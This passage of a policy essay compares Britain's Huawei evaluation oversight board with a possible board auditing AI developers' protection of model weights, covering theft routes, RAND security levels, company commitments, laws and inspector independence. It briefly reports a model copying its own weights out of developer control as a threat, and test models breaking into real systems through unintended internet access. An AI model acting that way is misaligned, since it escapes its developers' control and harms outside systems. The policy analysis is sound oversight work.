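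The law firm Skadden thought the report might be more damaging to Huawei because it found that Chinese interference had not caused the defects. Huawei had been dismissing its critics as politically motivated, which was harder to say of a government that cleared China and still documented the defects at length. Skadden evidently thought the findings reliable enough for its clients to act on, since it advised other makers of hardware and software to compare their own practices with them and to treat any fault they shared with Huawei as a high priority.

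Some of Huawei's political opponents trusted the technical work too. Tom Tugendhat, a Conservative MP who opposed letting Huawei into 5G, told Martin at the 2021 hearing that he had never questioned Martin's professional input. He also praised the "openness and frankness" of Ian Levy, the NCSC's technical director. But Martin complained to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy that some people had dismissed dozens of pages of published analysis because a think tank had told them it was wrong.

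Several critics thought the board was addressing too narrow a question. IT World Canada noted that the board had not dealt with the allegation that Chinese law could oblige Huawei to work with the country's intelligence agencies. Shoebridge (2019), in *Why is the UK Jeopardizing its Five Eyes Partnership over 5G?*, argued that Britain seemed intent on defending a decade-old decision despite changes in technology and strategy since then. Someone could accept every finding about Huawei's code and still raise these objections, because they concern the policy. Inspectors can establish how equipment behaves now, but not what a government might order its manufacturer to do in a future update.

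Other readers wanted the scheme extended beyond Huawei. Brian Honan, a security consultant quoted in PortSwigger's *Security concerns but no evidence of spying tied to Chinese vendor*, argued that someone should assess the risks of all suppliers' equipment, because China might not be the only state to take advantage of its manufacturers. Huawei made the same point in 2020, when it called for all vendors to face "an equally robust benchmark", according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no 'significant improvement' in Huawei's overall security practices*.

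### What Huawei repaired

Huawei's biggest promise was a programme to transform its software engineering. Its board of directors approved the programme in November 2018 with an initial budget of $2 billion over five years. That December its founder, Ren Zhengfei, explained in an open letter to all employees why the programme was necessary. Huawei's public estimates of how long the change would take ranged from three to five years. The NCSC's technical director thought five years was roughly the best case.

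The Oversight Board had no formal authority over Huawei's company-wide programme, but it wanted to see the plan and evidence that Huawei's products in Britain were improving. In 2020 it reported that the NCSC had still seen neither a credible plan nor a reasonable allocation of the money. Huawei's 5G products were slightly better than its 4G ones, but the NCSC saw no sign of a transformation. The inspectors also found that Huawei often modified freely available code without properly recording the changes, which makes the code harder to keep up to date.

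The programme was due to end in 2023, but the last published report covered 2020 and contained no separate verdict on the programme. The public therefore never learned whether the NCSC thought the money had made a difference.

The work on circuit boards running the ageing operating system went better. By the end of 2020 Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced just over half of them, and a quarter still needed work. The NCSC expected work in 2021 to reduce the risk to a manageable level.

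Even this success depended heavily on the NCSC. The Oversight Board recorded that the NCSC, not Huawei, had identified the problem, and that 18 months passed before anyone began work on the networks. Many of the updated circuit boards moved to Huawei's own operating system, and in 2019 the NCSC judged Huawei's plans for maintaining that system unsustainable. Operators may therefore have replaced an operating system that was out of mainstream support with one that Huawei might not maintain properly.

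Huawei usually repaired the particular faults the inspectors pointed out, so the inspections made British networks safer without making Huawei a much better manufacturer.

### The decisions of January and July 2020

The board had no power to decide whether operators could buy and use Huawei equipment. It wrote in 2019 that its conclusions would be only part of the evidence for a government review of telecoms suppliers.

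The government announced the review's final conclusions on 28 January 2020. The NCSC advised operators to keep "high-risk vendors", including Huawei, out of the core, the part of a network that controls the rest. Express & Star's *Huawei risk can be mitigated, cyber security experts say* (2020) reported that the NCSC also wanted them kept away from nuclear sites and military bases. Their share of the access network, which connects phones and other devices, could be no more than 35 per cent. The NCSC thought there was a realistic likelihood that Britain would otherwise become dependent on Huawei within three years. Levy said that Huawei had always been treated as a high-risk vendor.

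Two years of limited assurance had therefore not led to a ban. The NCSC required each high-risk vendor to have its own plan for managing the risk, and only Huawei had one, largely because of the centre in Banbury. Chatham House's *Britain Walks Post-Brexit Tightrope With Huawei Decision* (2020) described the outcome as an independent choice made under intense American pressure.

American sanctions soon upset it. The NCSC (2020) explained that the first round, in May 2019, had been manageable because the rules usually covered only products with more than 25 per cent American content, and because Huawei had stockpiled parts and could design many replacement chips itself. On 15 May 2020 the United States extended the rules to chips that Huawei had helped to design, whatever their American content, if the manufacturer used American technology or equipment to make them. Nearly every advanced chipmaker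 relied on such technology.

This affected Britain in two ways. The centre still belonged to a company on the American sanctions list, so Huawei might be unable to send it the affected equipment, designs and binaries. Moving the centre to a new company, as Huawei did that November, could solve this problem. The second problem would last longer, because Huawei would have to redesign its products around other companies' chips or make chips without American tools. The NCSC called making such chips "a truly Herculean task" that engineers would normally expect to take decades. It expected products made in such a hurry to have many more defects, and doubted that the centre could inspect enough of them.

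On 14 July the government announced that operators would have to remove Huawei from 5G networks by the end of 2027. The Oversight Board wrote that it had no input into either of the 2020 decisions. This was true of the board as a body, but its work influenced the July decision. The NCSC cited the board's reports when it predicted more defects, and it gave Huawei's past engineering as a reason to doubt that the company could redesign its products safely.

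### Whether the sanctions were the real reason

Kevan Jones, a Labour member of the Intelligence and Security Committee, said that American pressure had clearly swayed the government and that it made the July decision for geopolitical reasons rather than mainly for security (Taipei Times, 2020). The New Statesman quoted a milder version, that the facts had changed and the new assessment conveniently matched what Conservative MPs were demanding.

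Martin said the sanctions "blew the mitigation model apart", though he admitted that nobody would ever know whether Parliament would have accepted the January policy. *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, also attributed the new advice to doubts about whether Huawei could keep supplying equipment, rather than to a new assessment of China's intentions.

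These explanations are compatible, because the sanctions were a form of American pressure that also changed the technical facts on which the NCSC's advice depended. The NCSC could therefore follow the evidence and still reach the conclusion the US government wanted. An article on a telecoms news site, *The NCSC advice over Huawei is convoluted but ultimately makes sense* (2020), described the NCSC's reasoning as "a mixture of rigour and improvisation".

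The sanctions are a better argument against buying new equipment than for removing what operators had already installed. Alan Woodward, a professor of cyber security quoted in the New Statesman, pointed out that the centre had already vetted the installed equipment. The NCSC agreed that the new American rule did not affect maintenance, but feared that a later one might. In October 2020 Computer Weekly reported the NCSC's view that the existing equipment was manageable and that there was no basis for removing it faster. Ministers had also resisted a shorter timetable. In *2020 Statement on Huawei*, the Digital Secretary, Oliver Dowden (2020), warned that it would add costs and increase the risk of disruption to mobile networks.

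Removing Huawei also had a security drawback. Martin told the committee that it left Britain with two main suppliers, Nokia and Ericsson, a situation he called "shaky in resilience terms". Neither company had an evaluation centre like the one in Banbury.

### The law and the present position

The 2020 policy began as advice. To enforce it, the government introduced the Telecommunications (Security) Bill, which Parliament passed in November 2021. The Act let ministers restrict the use of high-risk vendors and placed security duties on all operators. Martin thought these general duties mattered more than the rules on Huawei, because even a supplier from a friendly country can have poor security. He said operators had told the government they were reaching the limits of what they could do voluntarily, and had asked for legislation.

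In October 2022 the government used the Act to make the policy on Huawei legally binding on 35 operators. They had until the end of 2023 to remove Huawei's equipment from the core of their networks, and have until the end of 2027, about a year from now, to remove it from 5G. The 2027 deadline does not cover all of Huawei's older mobile and broadband equipment. Some of that equipment may stay in use for longer, although the board that reported on its defects has closed.

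## What there is to assure when a developer protects its model weights

The HCSEC Oversight Board reported on equipment that operators had bought and installed. A board for AI developers would have to judge how well a company protects a set of files from being copied without permission. The files hold a model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training.

A model answers a question through a very long series of calculations, and the weights determine their results. The rest of the system is easier to replace, so a thief mainly needs the weights and enough computers to run them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes, which fits on a small external drive.

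Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field. Someone who steals the weights avoids that cost. Many of a model's safeguards are part of the weights, so someone who has the weights could remove the safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that thieves would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage developers to be careful.

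### Why a theft cannot be undone

A company that loses a password can change it. It can't change weights that are already on someone else's computer.

An incident at Anthropic illustrates the difference between having access to a model and having a copy of its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms, which prepare material for training models, exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. The models they used included Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider tipped Anthropic off in April 2026, and Anthropic then contained the problem within 90 minutes. Containment was possible because the contractors could only send requests to models on Anthropic's computers. If they had copied the weights, they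 could have kept using the models.

A theft may also go unnoticed, because copying a file leaves the original in place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is only weak evidence that none had occurred, because a thief would have good reason to keep quiet and a company that discovered a theft might prefer not to announce it.

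### How someone might steal weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, most of them at the American research institute RAND, is the standard catalogue of threats. It describes 38 ways to attack a developer. Broadly, a thief could steal the credentials of an employee who has access to the weights, or exploit a flaw in the developer's software. An employee could copy the weights for money, out of conviction or under threat. A supplier, such as a cloud company or a contractor, could be dishonest or careless. Someone could also enter a data centre and tamper with the machines.

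An attacker who fails to steal model weights by one route can try another, so inspectors who checked only the software would miss many weaknesses elsewhere. The centre in Banbury also had to look for software flaws, but it was not responsible for Huawei's office security.

A model might also copy its own weights to a computer outside the developer's control. Anthropic thinks this is one of eight ways a misbehaving model could do severe damage, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on a report the company published in August. Mowshowitz was not convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop future models from doing it.

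### The five security levels

Nevo and colleagues also proposed a scale of five security levels, which most later work on weight security uses. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), a paper on catching thefts in progress, summarises the levels as follows:

| Level | What the developer's defences can do |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely stop amateurs |
| SL2 | Likely stop most opportunistic professionals, who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
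| SL3 | Likely stop cybercrime syndicates or insiders |
| SL4 | Likely stop most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions |

The "institutions" at the top two levels are in practice mostly state intelligence agencies. The levels differ partly in how much the agency wants the weights, with the developer being one target among many at SL4 and a top priority at SL5.

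The scale ranks defences by the attackers they can stop, so it is easy for outsiders to understand but harder for inspectors to use. Inspectors can check whether a company restricts access to its weights, but they have to judge whether those restrictions would defeat a foreign intelligence agency. Even the definition of SL5 uses the weaker "plausibly" in place of "likely". A conclusive test would need attackers with expertise years ahead of anything public, and few agencies with such people would lend them out.

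A company can also fall to a lower security level without changing anything, because attackers improve. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's proposal for a national effort to reach the top level, warned that AI models would increasingly help attackers with few resources.

In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) presented the break-in as a sign of how vulnerable leading AI companies are. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reported that the researchers did it as security testing and reached private code. A company may guard its model weights more strictly than its code. Still, on a scale of attacker capability, three people at a small firm are much closer to the bottom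 than to the top.

### Work on the scale since 2024

Nothing has replaced the five levels, but researchers have tried to make them more precise. In the most ambitious attempt, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first revision of a standard for AI data centres at the top level. They argued that frontier AI needs its own security standards, which developers can update and which get in the way of research as little as possible. Inspectors can compare a data centre with the standard's written requirements instead of having to imagine what a spy agency might do. But a data centre could meet every requirement and still be open to an unforeseen attack.

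*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a related project of the Institute for Security and Technology, has brought together more than 50 participants to write a standard and a technical plan. They include decision-makers from AI developers, data centre operators and chip suppliers. These people know what is practical, though some work for companies that would have to pay to meet the standard.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* deals with a narrower problem, in which an intruder who controls a developer's computers smuggles weights out inside what look like ordinary answers to users. It proposes checking the model's outputs to detect this. The aim is to make a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours, and so help a developer move from SL3 to SL4. An inspector could find this useful because it puts a number on how fast weights could leak, which others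 can examine and dispute.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) extended the approach to know-how, meaning the techniques and design choices that make AI systems better. It identified 44 ways to steal know-how and proposed five matching security levels. RAND considers know-how far harder to contain than weights. A company can keep its weights in a few places, but its know-how is spread across documents, code, messages and people's heads, and an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation. A board would therefore be sensible to start with weights. Even if it judged them well protected, a rival might still be able to steal the methods for training a similar model.

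### What developers claim

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that security varied across the industry and might not be enough against sophisticated attackers. Some developers had committed to protecting weights from cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which roughly corresponds to SL3. Others had made no public commitment on security.

Anthropic makes a fairly specific commitment in its safety policy, which sets a series of AI Safety Levels. A model at the third level, ASL-3, must meet the ASL-3 security standard. These levels are separate from RAND's, so ASL-3 is not the same as SL3. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a comparison of company policies, quotes the test for meeting the standard, which is whether the company is "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The standard covers attackers such as criminal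 groups, corporate spies, terrorists and employees. It covers state-sponsored hackers only if they use broad, untargeted methods.

The standard does not cover sophisticated insiders, who are some of the people best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic's policy defines them as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request it for a limited time. It is also not obvious from the policy how it classifies people at cloud companies who can reach those systems. An outsider could easily read "protected against employees" as a stronger claim than it is.

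*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also criticises Anthropic for lacking a measurable threshold. The company gave a vague estimate of the resources it would devote to security, which is only a rough indication of how much protection those resources provide. A board would likewise be unable to say at what point the company had broken a promise to be "highly protected".

In May 2025 Anthropic published a report on how it had implemented the standard, with sections on threats, access controls, monitoring and audits. It has since begun publishing regular assessments of the risks from its models. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on weight security. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long, and its "Model weight security" subsection takes up less than a page.

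In August, however, Anthropic wrote that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). It put sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with state hackers who combine flaws that nobody else knows about. It added that no frontier developer met that bar.

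### Who has checked

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. According to Faisal's account, the newspaper's sources for the ratings were two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither was "even fully at Rand SL-3".

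Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a fair objection to the exact rating. An outside reviewer can read a company's public documents, interview people and probe its internet-facing systems, but can't see who has permission to read the weights. The reviewer might therefore miss strong internal defences as easily as weak ones.

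The objection does less to weaken the main conclusion, that a capable state could probably steal the weights, because Anthropic conceded much the same in its own August report. The published case about OpenAI depends more on Rosen and the unnamed sources. Reuters could not verify the story. Faisal's account gives a rating for both companies but none of the evidence behind it, so readers can't tell what either company would need to fix.

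Outsiders have examined other claims more openly. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed the section on AI that automates research in Anthropic's February report. It published its original review and an updated one, and explained its methods. It also expected Anthropic to revise the public report. This shows that a developer can let outsiders examine its claims and publish what they think, but METR's review did not cover weight security. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing Anthropic, could have requested an external review of the August report, but Mowshowitz noted that it had not.

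### How the task differs from inspecting Huawei

The centre could study one version of a base station's software for months, and its findings stayed true of that version. But a developer's defences change all the time, as people join and leave, teams rent new computers and managers grant exceptions to meet deadlines. A finding about who can read the weights may be wrong a week later. A board would have to examine how the company controls such changes, as well as its defences on a particular day.

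Britain inspected Huawei because it feared what the company, or the Chinese government acting through it, might do. An AI developer is the likely victim if its model weights are stolen, and wants to prevent the theft. Inspectors could therefore expect more willing help and would have less reason to suspect the company of deceiving them, though they would still have to consider disloyal employees.

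But the developer carries the burden of preventing a theft that would also harm others. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports Rosen's view that better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access. All of this could slow the development of new models. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to". Inspectors would probably find shortcuts more often than sabotage, as the inspectors at Huawei did.

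Huawei's inspectors could report to customers who understood the equipment. BT and Vodafone ran it and could redesign their networks if the centre found a flaw. Nobody is in that position with model weights. A business that pays to use a model over the internet can't add any protection to the weights, and might lose little if someone stole them. Cloud companies know a lot about the machines that run the models, but a board would have to inspect their security too. If a board could give only limited assurance, almost nobody except the developer and its cloud companies could do anything about it directly.

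An AI board could have fewer places to inspect. Operators had Huawei equipment all over the country, whereas a developer can in principle keep its weights in a few data centres. In the May 2025 talk *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, the speaker said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected developers to increasingly keep them only in data centres. If they do, inspectors could visit every site, which the centre could never have done with Huawei's equipment. Security at each site would also matter more, because a thief needs only one complete copy of the weights.

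The last difference is that repairs made after a theft of model weights protect only the next model. The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018, and Huawei usually repaired the particular faults it pointed out. Even the critical flaws of 2019 left operators time to protect their networks. An AI developer can repair its flaws just as well if someone finds them before a thief does. A board would therefore need evidence from simulated attacks and from near misses, such as the contractors' use of Mythos Preview, rather than waiting for thefts to show whether the defences worked.

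### An equivalent of binary equivalence

Binary equivalence linked the source code that inspectors had read to the program running in the network. A developer would have to show that the defences inspectors had examined were the ones guarding every copy of the weights. It could do so in four similar steps:

1. The developer lists every place where the weights exist and the defences that are supposed to protect each one.
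2. Inspectors collect the real settings from the running systems themselves, including which people and machines can read the files.
3. They compare these settings with the list, and the developer explains any differences.
4. They search for copies that are not on the list.

The list in the first step would have to include backups, partly trained versions, copies at cloud companies, and models that haven't been released to the public. A board that inspected only released models could miss the weights most worth stealing. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's August report covers a "Model 2", which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and which the company intends to use only internally.

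Altered copies complicate the list further. Inspectors can recognise an exact copy by its fingerprint, a short number that a program calculates from the whole file. Compressing the model or training it a little more changes the fingerprint completely, but the new version may be almost as useful to a thief.

The second and third steps come closest to what the centre did. A company's written security policy is like source code because it describes what should happen, and the settings on its machines are like the binary. Inspectors can largely automate the comparison between the two. To assess human habits, such as whether guards check passes, they would have to rely on observation and surprise tests.

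The fourth step has no good counterpart in Banbury. An operator knew which devices it had bought, but a developer may have copies it has forgotten or never knew about. Even a company that tries to be careful can misunderstand its own systems. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents during testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traced these to a wrong setting in another company's test environment, which had given the models internet access. Mowshowitz put the number of test runs with unintended access at 141,006, and wrote that Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. These runs did not involve stolen weights, but like Huawei's incomplete deliveries of source code, they are a strong reason not to assume that an honest developer's list of copies is complete.

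A missing entry could matter more than everything on the list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer keeps weights in 20 places. Inspectors have checked 19 of them, and a thief has a 0.1 per cent chance of stealing the weights from each in a given year. The last is a forgotten backup, where the chance is 10 per cent. If the chances are independent, the total risk is 1 − (0.999¹⁹ × 0.9), or about 12 per cent, nearly all of it from the backup. The centre learned something useful about eight of Huawei's builds by verifying them, but inspectors who had verified 19 copies out of 20 would still know little about whether the weights were safe.

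Better hardware might make the search easier. *AI Security Priorities* proposes hardware that would enforce the protection of weights. If the weights stayed encrypted everywhere except inside approved chips, a stray copy would be useless without a key. Inspectors could then count the chips able to unlock the weights instead of searching for copies, but they would have to trust the chips and whoever made them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years.

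Inspectors would also have to repeat the demonstration, because a developer could open a new route to its weights the day after they left, whereas a Huawei build that matched its source code once would continue to match. Even a perfect match would show only that the developer was using the defences it had described on paper. Inspectors would still have to attack those defences to learn whether they worked.

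## Access, staff and independence for a board on weight security

A board could reliably judge how well a developer protects its weights only if four premises hold:

1. A developer would submit to inspection, or someone could make it do so.
2. The inspectors would have enough access to judge the defences around every important copy of the weights.
3. The board could hire and keep enough people who know how capable attackers steal secrets.
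4. The board's judgement would be independent of both the developer and the government.

All four conditions held well enough in the Huawei case for the board to reach a critical verdict that the company accepted. AI developers differ from Huawei on each condition, though not always for the worse.

### What would make a developer submit

Huawei let inspectors read its code so that it could keep selling to British operators. No government has similar leverage over the leading AI developers. Most of them are American, and a threat to ban their products would be hard to believe because the American government has little wish to shut them out. President Trump met their executives in September 2026 and repeatedly praised them for a technology that would bring "unbelievable growth" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

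The companies did promise at that meeting to let outsiders check some of their work. Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's term for AI. The accord has fewer than 400 words and four substantive points, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have internal controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of its board of directors to oversee the results. The controls should catch dangerous abilities, such as helping with chemical weapons, and stop models from hacking other people's systems. Mascellino's summary does not mention theft of the developer's own weights.

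Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company has agreed to hire its auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for its technical controls by 31 January 2027. The promises are voluntary, and nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish. The auditors will report to the company's directors, and none of the four points includes a promise to publish. Earlier voluntary commitments, which the White House (2023) obtained from 15 companies, did cover safeguards for unreleased weights but set up no yearly audit of them.

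State laws go further on weights. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large frontier developers publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. A company that misstates its compliance risks a penalty of up to $1 million. But the law requires no outside audit and lets companies redact the framework for security reasons. It also requires developers to report a theft of weights only if the theft causes death or injury, so under that rule a developer might not have to report a theft by a foreign intelligence agency. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

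Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The auditors will probably check each company against its own published framework. If so, they will have to look at weight security wherever the company has made a commitment about it in the framework, though a vague commitment would be easy to meet.

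The European Commission is in the position most like Britain's with Huawei, because it can restrict access to a large market and most of the companies are foreign. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, appoint outside experts to help, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission has no intelligence agency, and the act's rules on confidential information would probably keep most of its experts' findings private.

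Governments can also set conditions as customers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, recommends that governments require audits of the companies they buy from, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defence. A contract could specifically cover weight security and give the government the right to publish the findings. Such a contract would bind only companies that want government work, and a government that relied heavily on one developer's model could not easily stop buying it.

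| Lever | Does it reach weight security? | Do results become public? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Not in its four points as reported | No promise to publish |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for unreleased weights | The company's own framework, with redactions |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | The company's own framework |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Probably, through the framework | First audits due in 2028 |
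| EU AI Act | Yes, for the most capable models | Probably not in any detail |
| Government contracts | If the contract says so | If the contract says so |

Nothing here gives a public body both the right to inspect a developer's defences and a duty to publish what it finds. But the accord will soon give all six companies an outside auditor, and extending those audits to weight security would be easier than starting afresh. The accord's signatories also accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

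A developer would probably agree to inspection, because it would be the victim if its weights were stolen. But it can fix problems identified in a confidential report, and gains little by telling its customers about them. A government that wanted a board with the power to publish would therefore need a law or a condition in its contracts.

### Getting past the developer's suppliers

The National Security Adviser kept the Banbury inspectors on Huawei's payroll partly because the company's confidentiality agreements with its suppliers would have restricted what outsiders could see. This worked because Huawei already had the suppliers' information and could show it to its employees. A developer that rents computers from a cloud company often doesn't have the information an inspector would need. The cloud company knows which of its engineers can reach the machines, how it vets those engineers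 and how it updates the software underneath the developer's own. If it doesn't tell the developer, an inspector on the developer's payroll won't find out either. Chipmakers have similar reasons to keep the inner workings of their chips secret.

Employing the inspectors would therefore solve most of the problem at companies that run their own data centres, such as Google and Meta, but much less of it elsewhere. Microsoft and Amazon, which rent computers to AI developers, attended the September meeting but did not sign the accord, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia signed, but the accord concerns controls on frontier models and gives nobody the right to study Nvidia's chips.

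Developers could write the inspectors' rights into their contracts with suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires banks to obtain rights of access and inspection, for themselves and their regulators, from companies that supply their critical computer services. The leading AI developers are among the cloud companies' biggest customers, so they could presumably get the same terms. Access to chip designs would be harder to get. A board might have to rely on the chipmaker's word about them, and should then say so in its verdict.

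Developers could also object that every inspector is one more person who might steal the weights or reveal how the defences work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and that different auditors see different parts of the operation. Inspectors need to know who can read the weights, but they never need to read the weights themselves. Searching for forgotten copies is more intrusive because it covers much of the company's storage. The developer's staff could run a search program supplied by the board while an inspector watched, who would see only the matches.

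This would be far more access than outsiders usually get. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators could usually only send requests to a model, often for a short time, and rarely if ever received even basic documents about its training. They propose four levels of confidence for audits. The lowest matches the best current practice, and only the highest would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company. The top two are not yet feasible, but a board on weight security might not need them, since a developer would be more likely to hide shortcuts than to fake its defences.

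Inspectors also need to come often, because a developer's defences keep changing. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are also evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. For a company's general security, Brundage and colleagues suggest a thorough assessment once or twice a year, with automatic monitoring of settings in between. A resident staff like the one in Banbury could do this more easily than auditors who visit once a year, which is the best reason to copy that part of the Huawei arrangement.

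A developer might still refuse to show the inspectors something. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without adequate justification. A board that did this could reach a useful verdict without seeing everything.

### Finding the people

HCSEC had about 40 staff in Banbury for one manufacturer, Huawei, and found them hard to recruit. Its Oversight Board reported in 2018 that security clearance requirements had ruled out a significant number of potential recruits, and that few people had both the right skills and a chance of clearance. At the same number per company, the six companies in the White House accord would need about 240 inspectors. This is a rough guide, because the work is different and one team could inspect several developers.

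Competition for staff is also a serious obstacle. AI developers need the same people as the board would, to build their own defences, and can pay them partly in shares that may become very valuable. Brundage and colleagues note that government agencies struggle to match private salaries.

It helps here if the developers pay the inspectors, because salaries then need not follow civil service scales. But they would have to pay in cash rather than shares, because an inspector who owned shares in a developer could lose money by reporting that its most valuable asset, the model weights, could be stolen. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in a company they audit, and require everyone else on the team to disclose any they own.

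Most of the work also consists of ordinary security tasks, such as checking who can read a file, testing a network and watching for disloyal employees. Many firms offer penetration testing, in which experts attack a client's systems with permission and report how they got in. In the Bank of England's CBEST scheme, for example, approved testers imitate real attackers against banks' live systems. A board could hire such firms for particular tests and keep a smaller permanent staff.

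These firms know much less than an intelligence agency about how the most capable states attack. GCHQ and its American counterpart, the National Security Agency, defend against foreign spies and also break into systems themselves. They could lend the board staff and choose which attacks the testers should imitate, without giving their reasons for the choice, much as GCHQ directed the Banbury centre's basic research into tools and techniques. No commercial auditor or charity could easily replace their knowledge of attacks, which is a strong reason to give an intelligence agency a role in the board.

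A simulated attack can clearly show that defences are poor if the testers get in easily, but it is less able to show that they are strong, even with an agency's help. Brundage and colleagues point out that a real state attacker might still succeed where the testers failed.

AI models could do some of the inspectors' work, as Hacktron's researchers showed when they used Claude to break into OpenAI. The board would then depend on products made by the companies it was inspecting. It could reduce this problem by using one developer's model to look for flaws in another's defences, provided the findings did not reach the first developer.

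### Independence from the developer

It can be dangerous for a company to employ its own inspectors. Brundage and colleagues describe how the American aviation regulator let Boeing employees act on its behalf in certifying the 737 MAX. Boeing certified 96 per cent of the parts itself. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. In internal surveys, 39 per cent of the employees who represented the regulator perceived undue pressure from management, and 29 per cent feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

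The inspectors in Banbury had a similar dual role but worked under managers whom GCHQ had helped choose, and they seem to have been freer to criticise. Boeing's managers often overruled technical experts to keep the company on schedule. AI developers are racing each other to release new models, so their inspectors might face pressure more like that at Boeing than at Huawei.

It would be safer for a separate organisation to hire, pay and promote the board's inspectors. The developer could sign a contract giving them the same access as its own security staff. With cloud companies involved, even the developer's employees would not see everything, so there is less reason than there was in Banbury to accept the conflict of interest created by having the company employ its own inspectors.

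### Independence from the government

Britain had fewer reasons to flatter Huawei than America has to flatter its AI developers. The developers' success helps the American economy, and government agencies may depend on their models. Intelligence agencies may also want to stay on good terms with the companies to get early access to new models. The industry's influence is already visible in the accord. Stan cites news reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed the accord to Trump and then drafted it.

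The government, however, has a strong interest in learning the truth about weight security. An executive order of June 2026 aims to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", as quoted in EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). If officials believed a developer's false assurances, a rival state could steal a valuable technology.

Officials have much less reason to tell the public about a weakness, because they can press a developer to repair it and keep both the weakness and the repair secret. In August the White House had no plans to reveal to the public even its framework for vetting frontier models before their release (Forlini, 2026), though it shared the details with companies that might take part. Britain stopped publishing its Huawei reports without changing any of the board's rules. So a government-led board on weight security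 would probably be honest with ministers, but the public could not count on hearing from it unless a law required it to publish.

Inspectors would also learn how to reach the weights, and an intelligence agency might find that knowledge useful for its own purposes. The HCSEC Oversight Board wrote openly that the Banbury centre gave the government insight into Huawei's British strategies and product ranges. A foreign developer would have good reason to refuse inspectors from an intelligence agency. Even a domestic developer might insist that the inspectors' notes stay with the board.

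### Chair, seats, money and tests

The head of the NCSC chaired the Huawei board while also running the strategy it judged. For AI, the chair could be someone with no such stake, perhaps a retired judge or a former regulator, with full security clearance and a fixed term. The agency's technical director could sit on the board and advise it about threats. An outside chair would know less about security and might defer to the agency on every technical question, so the board would also need independent security experts. Stan reports that the White House instead chose the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies, to chair the task force that agreed the companies' deadlines.

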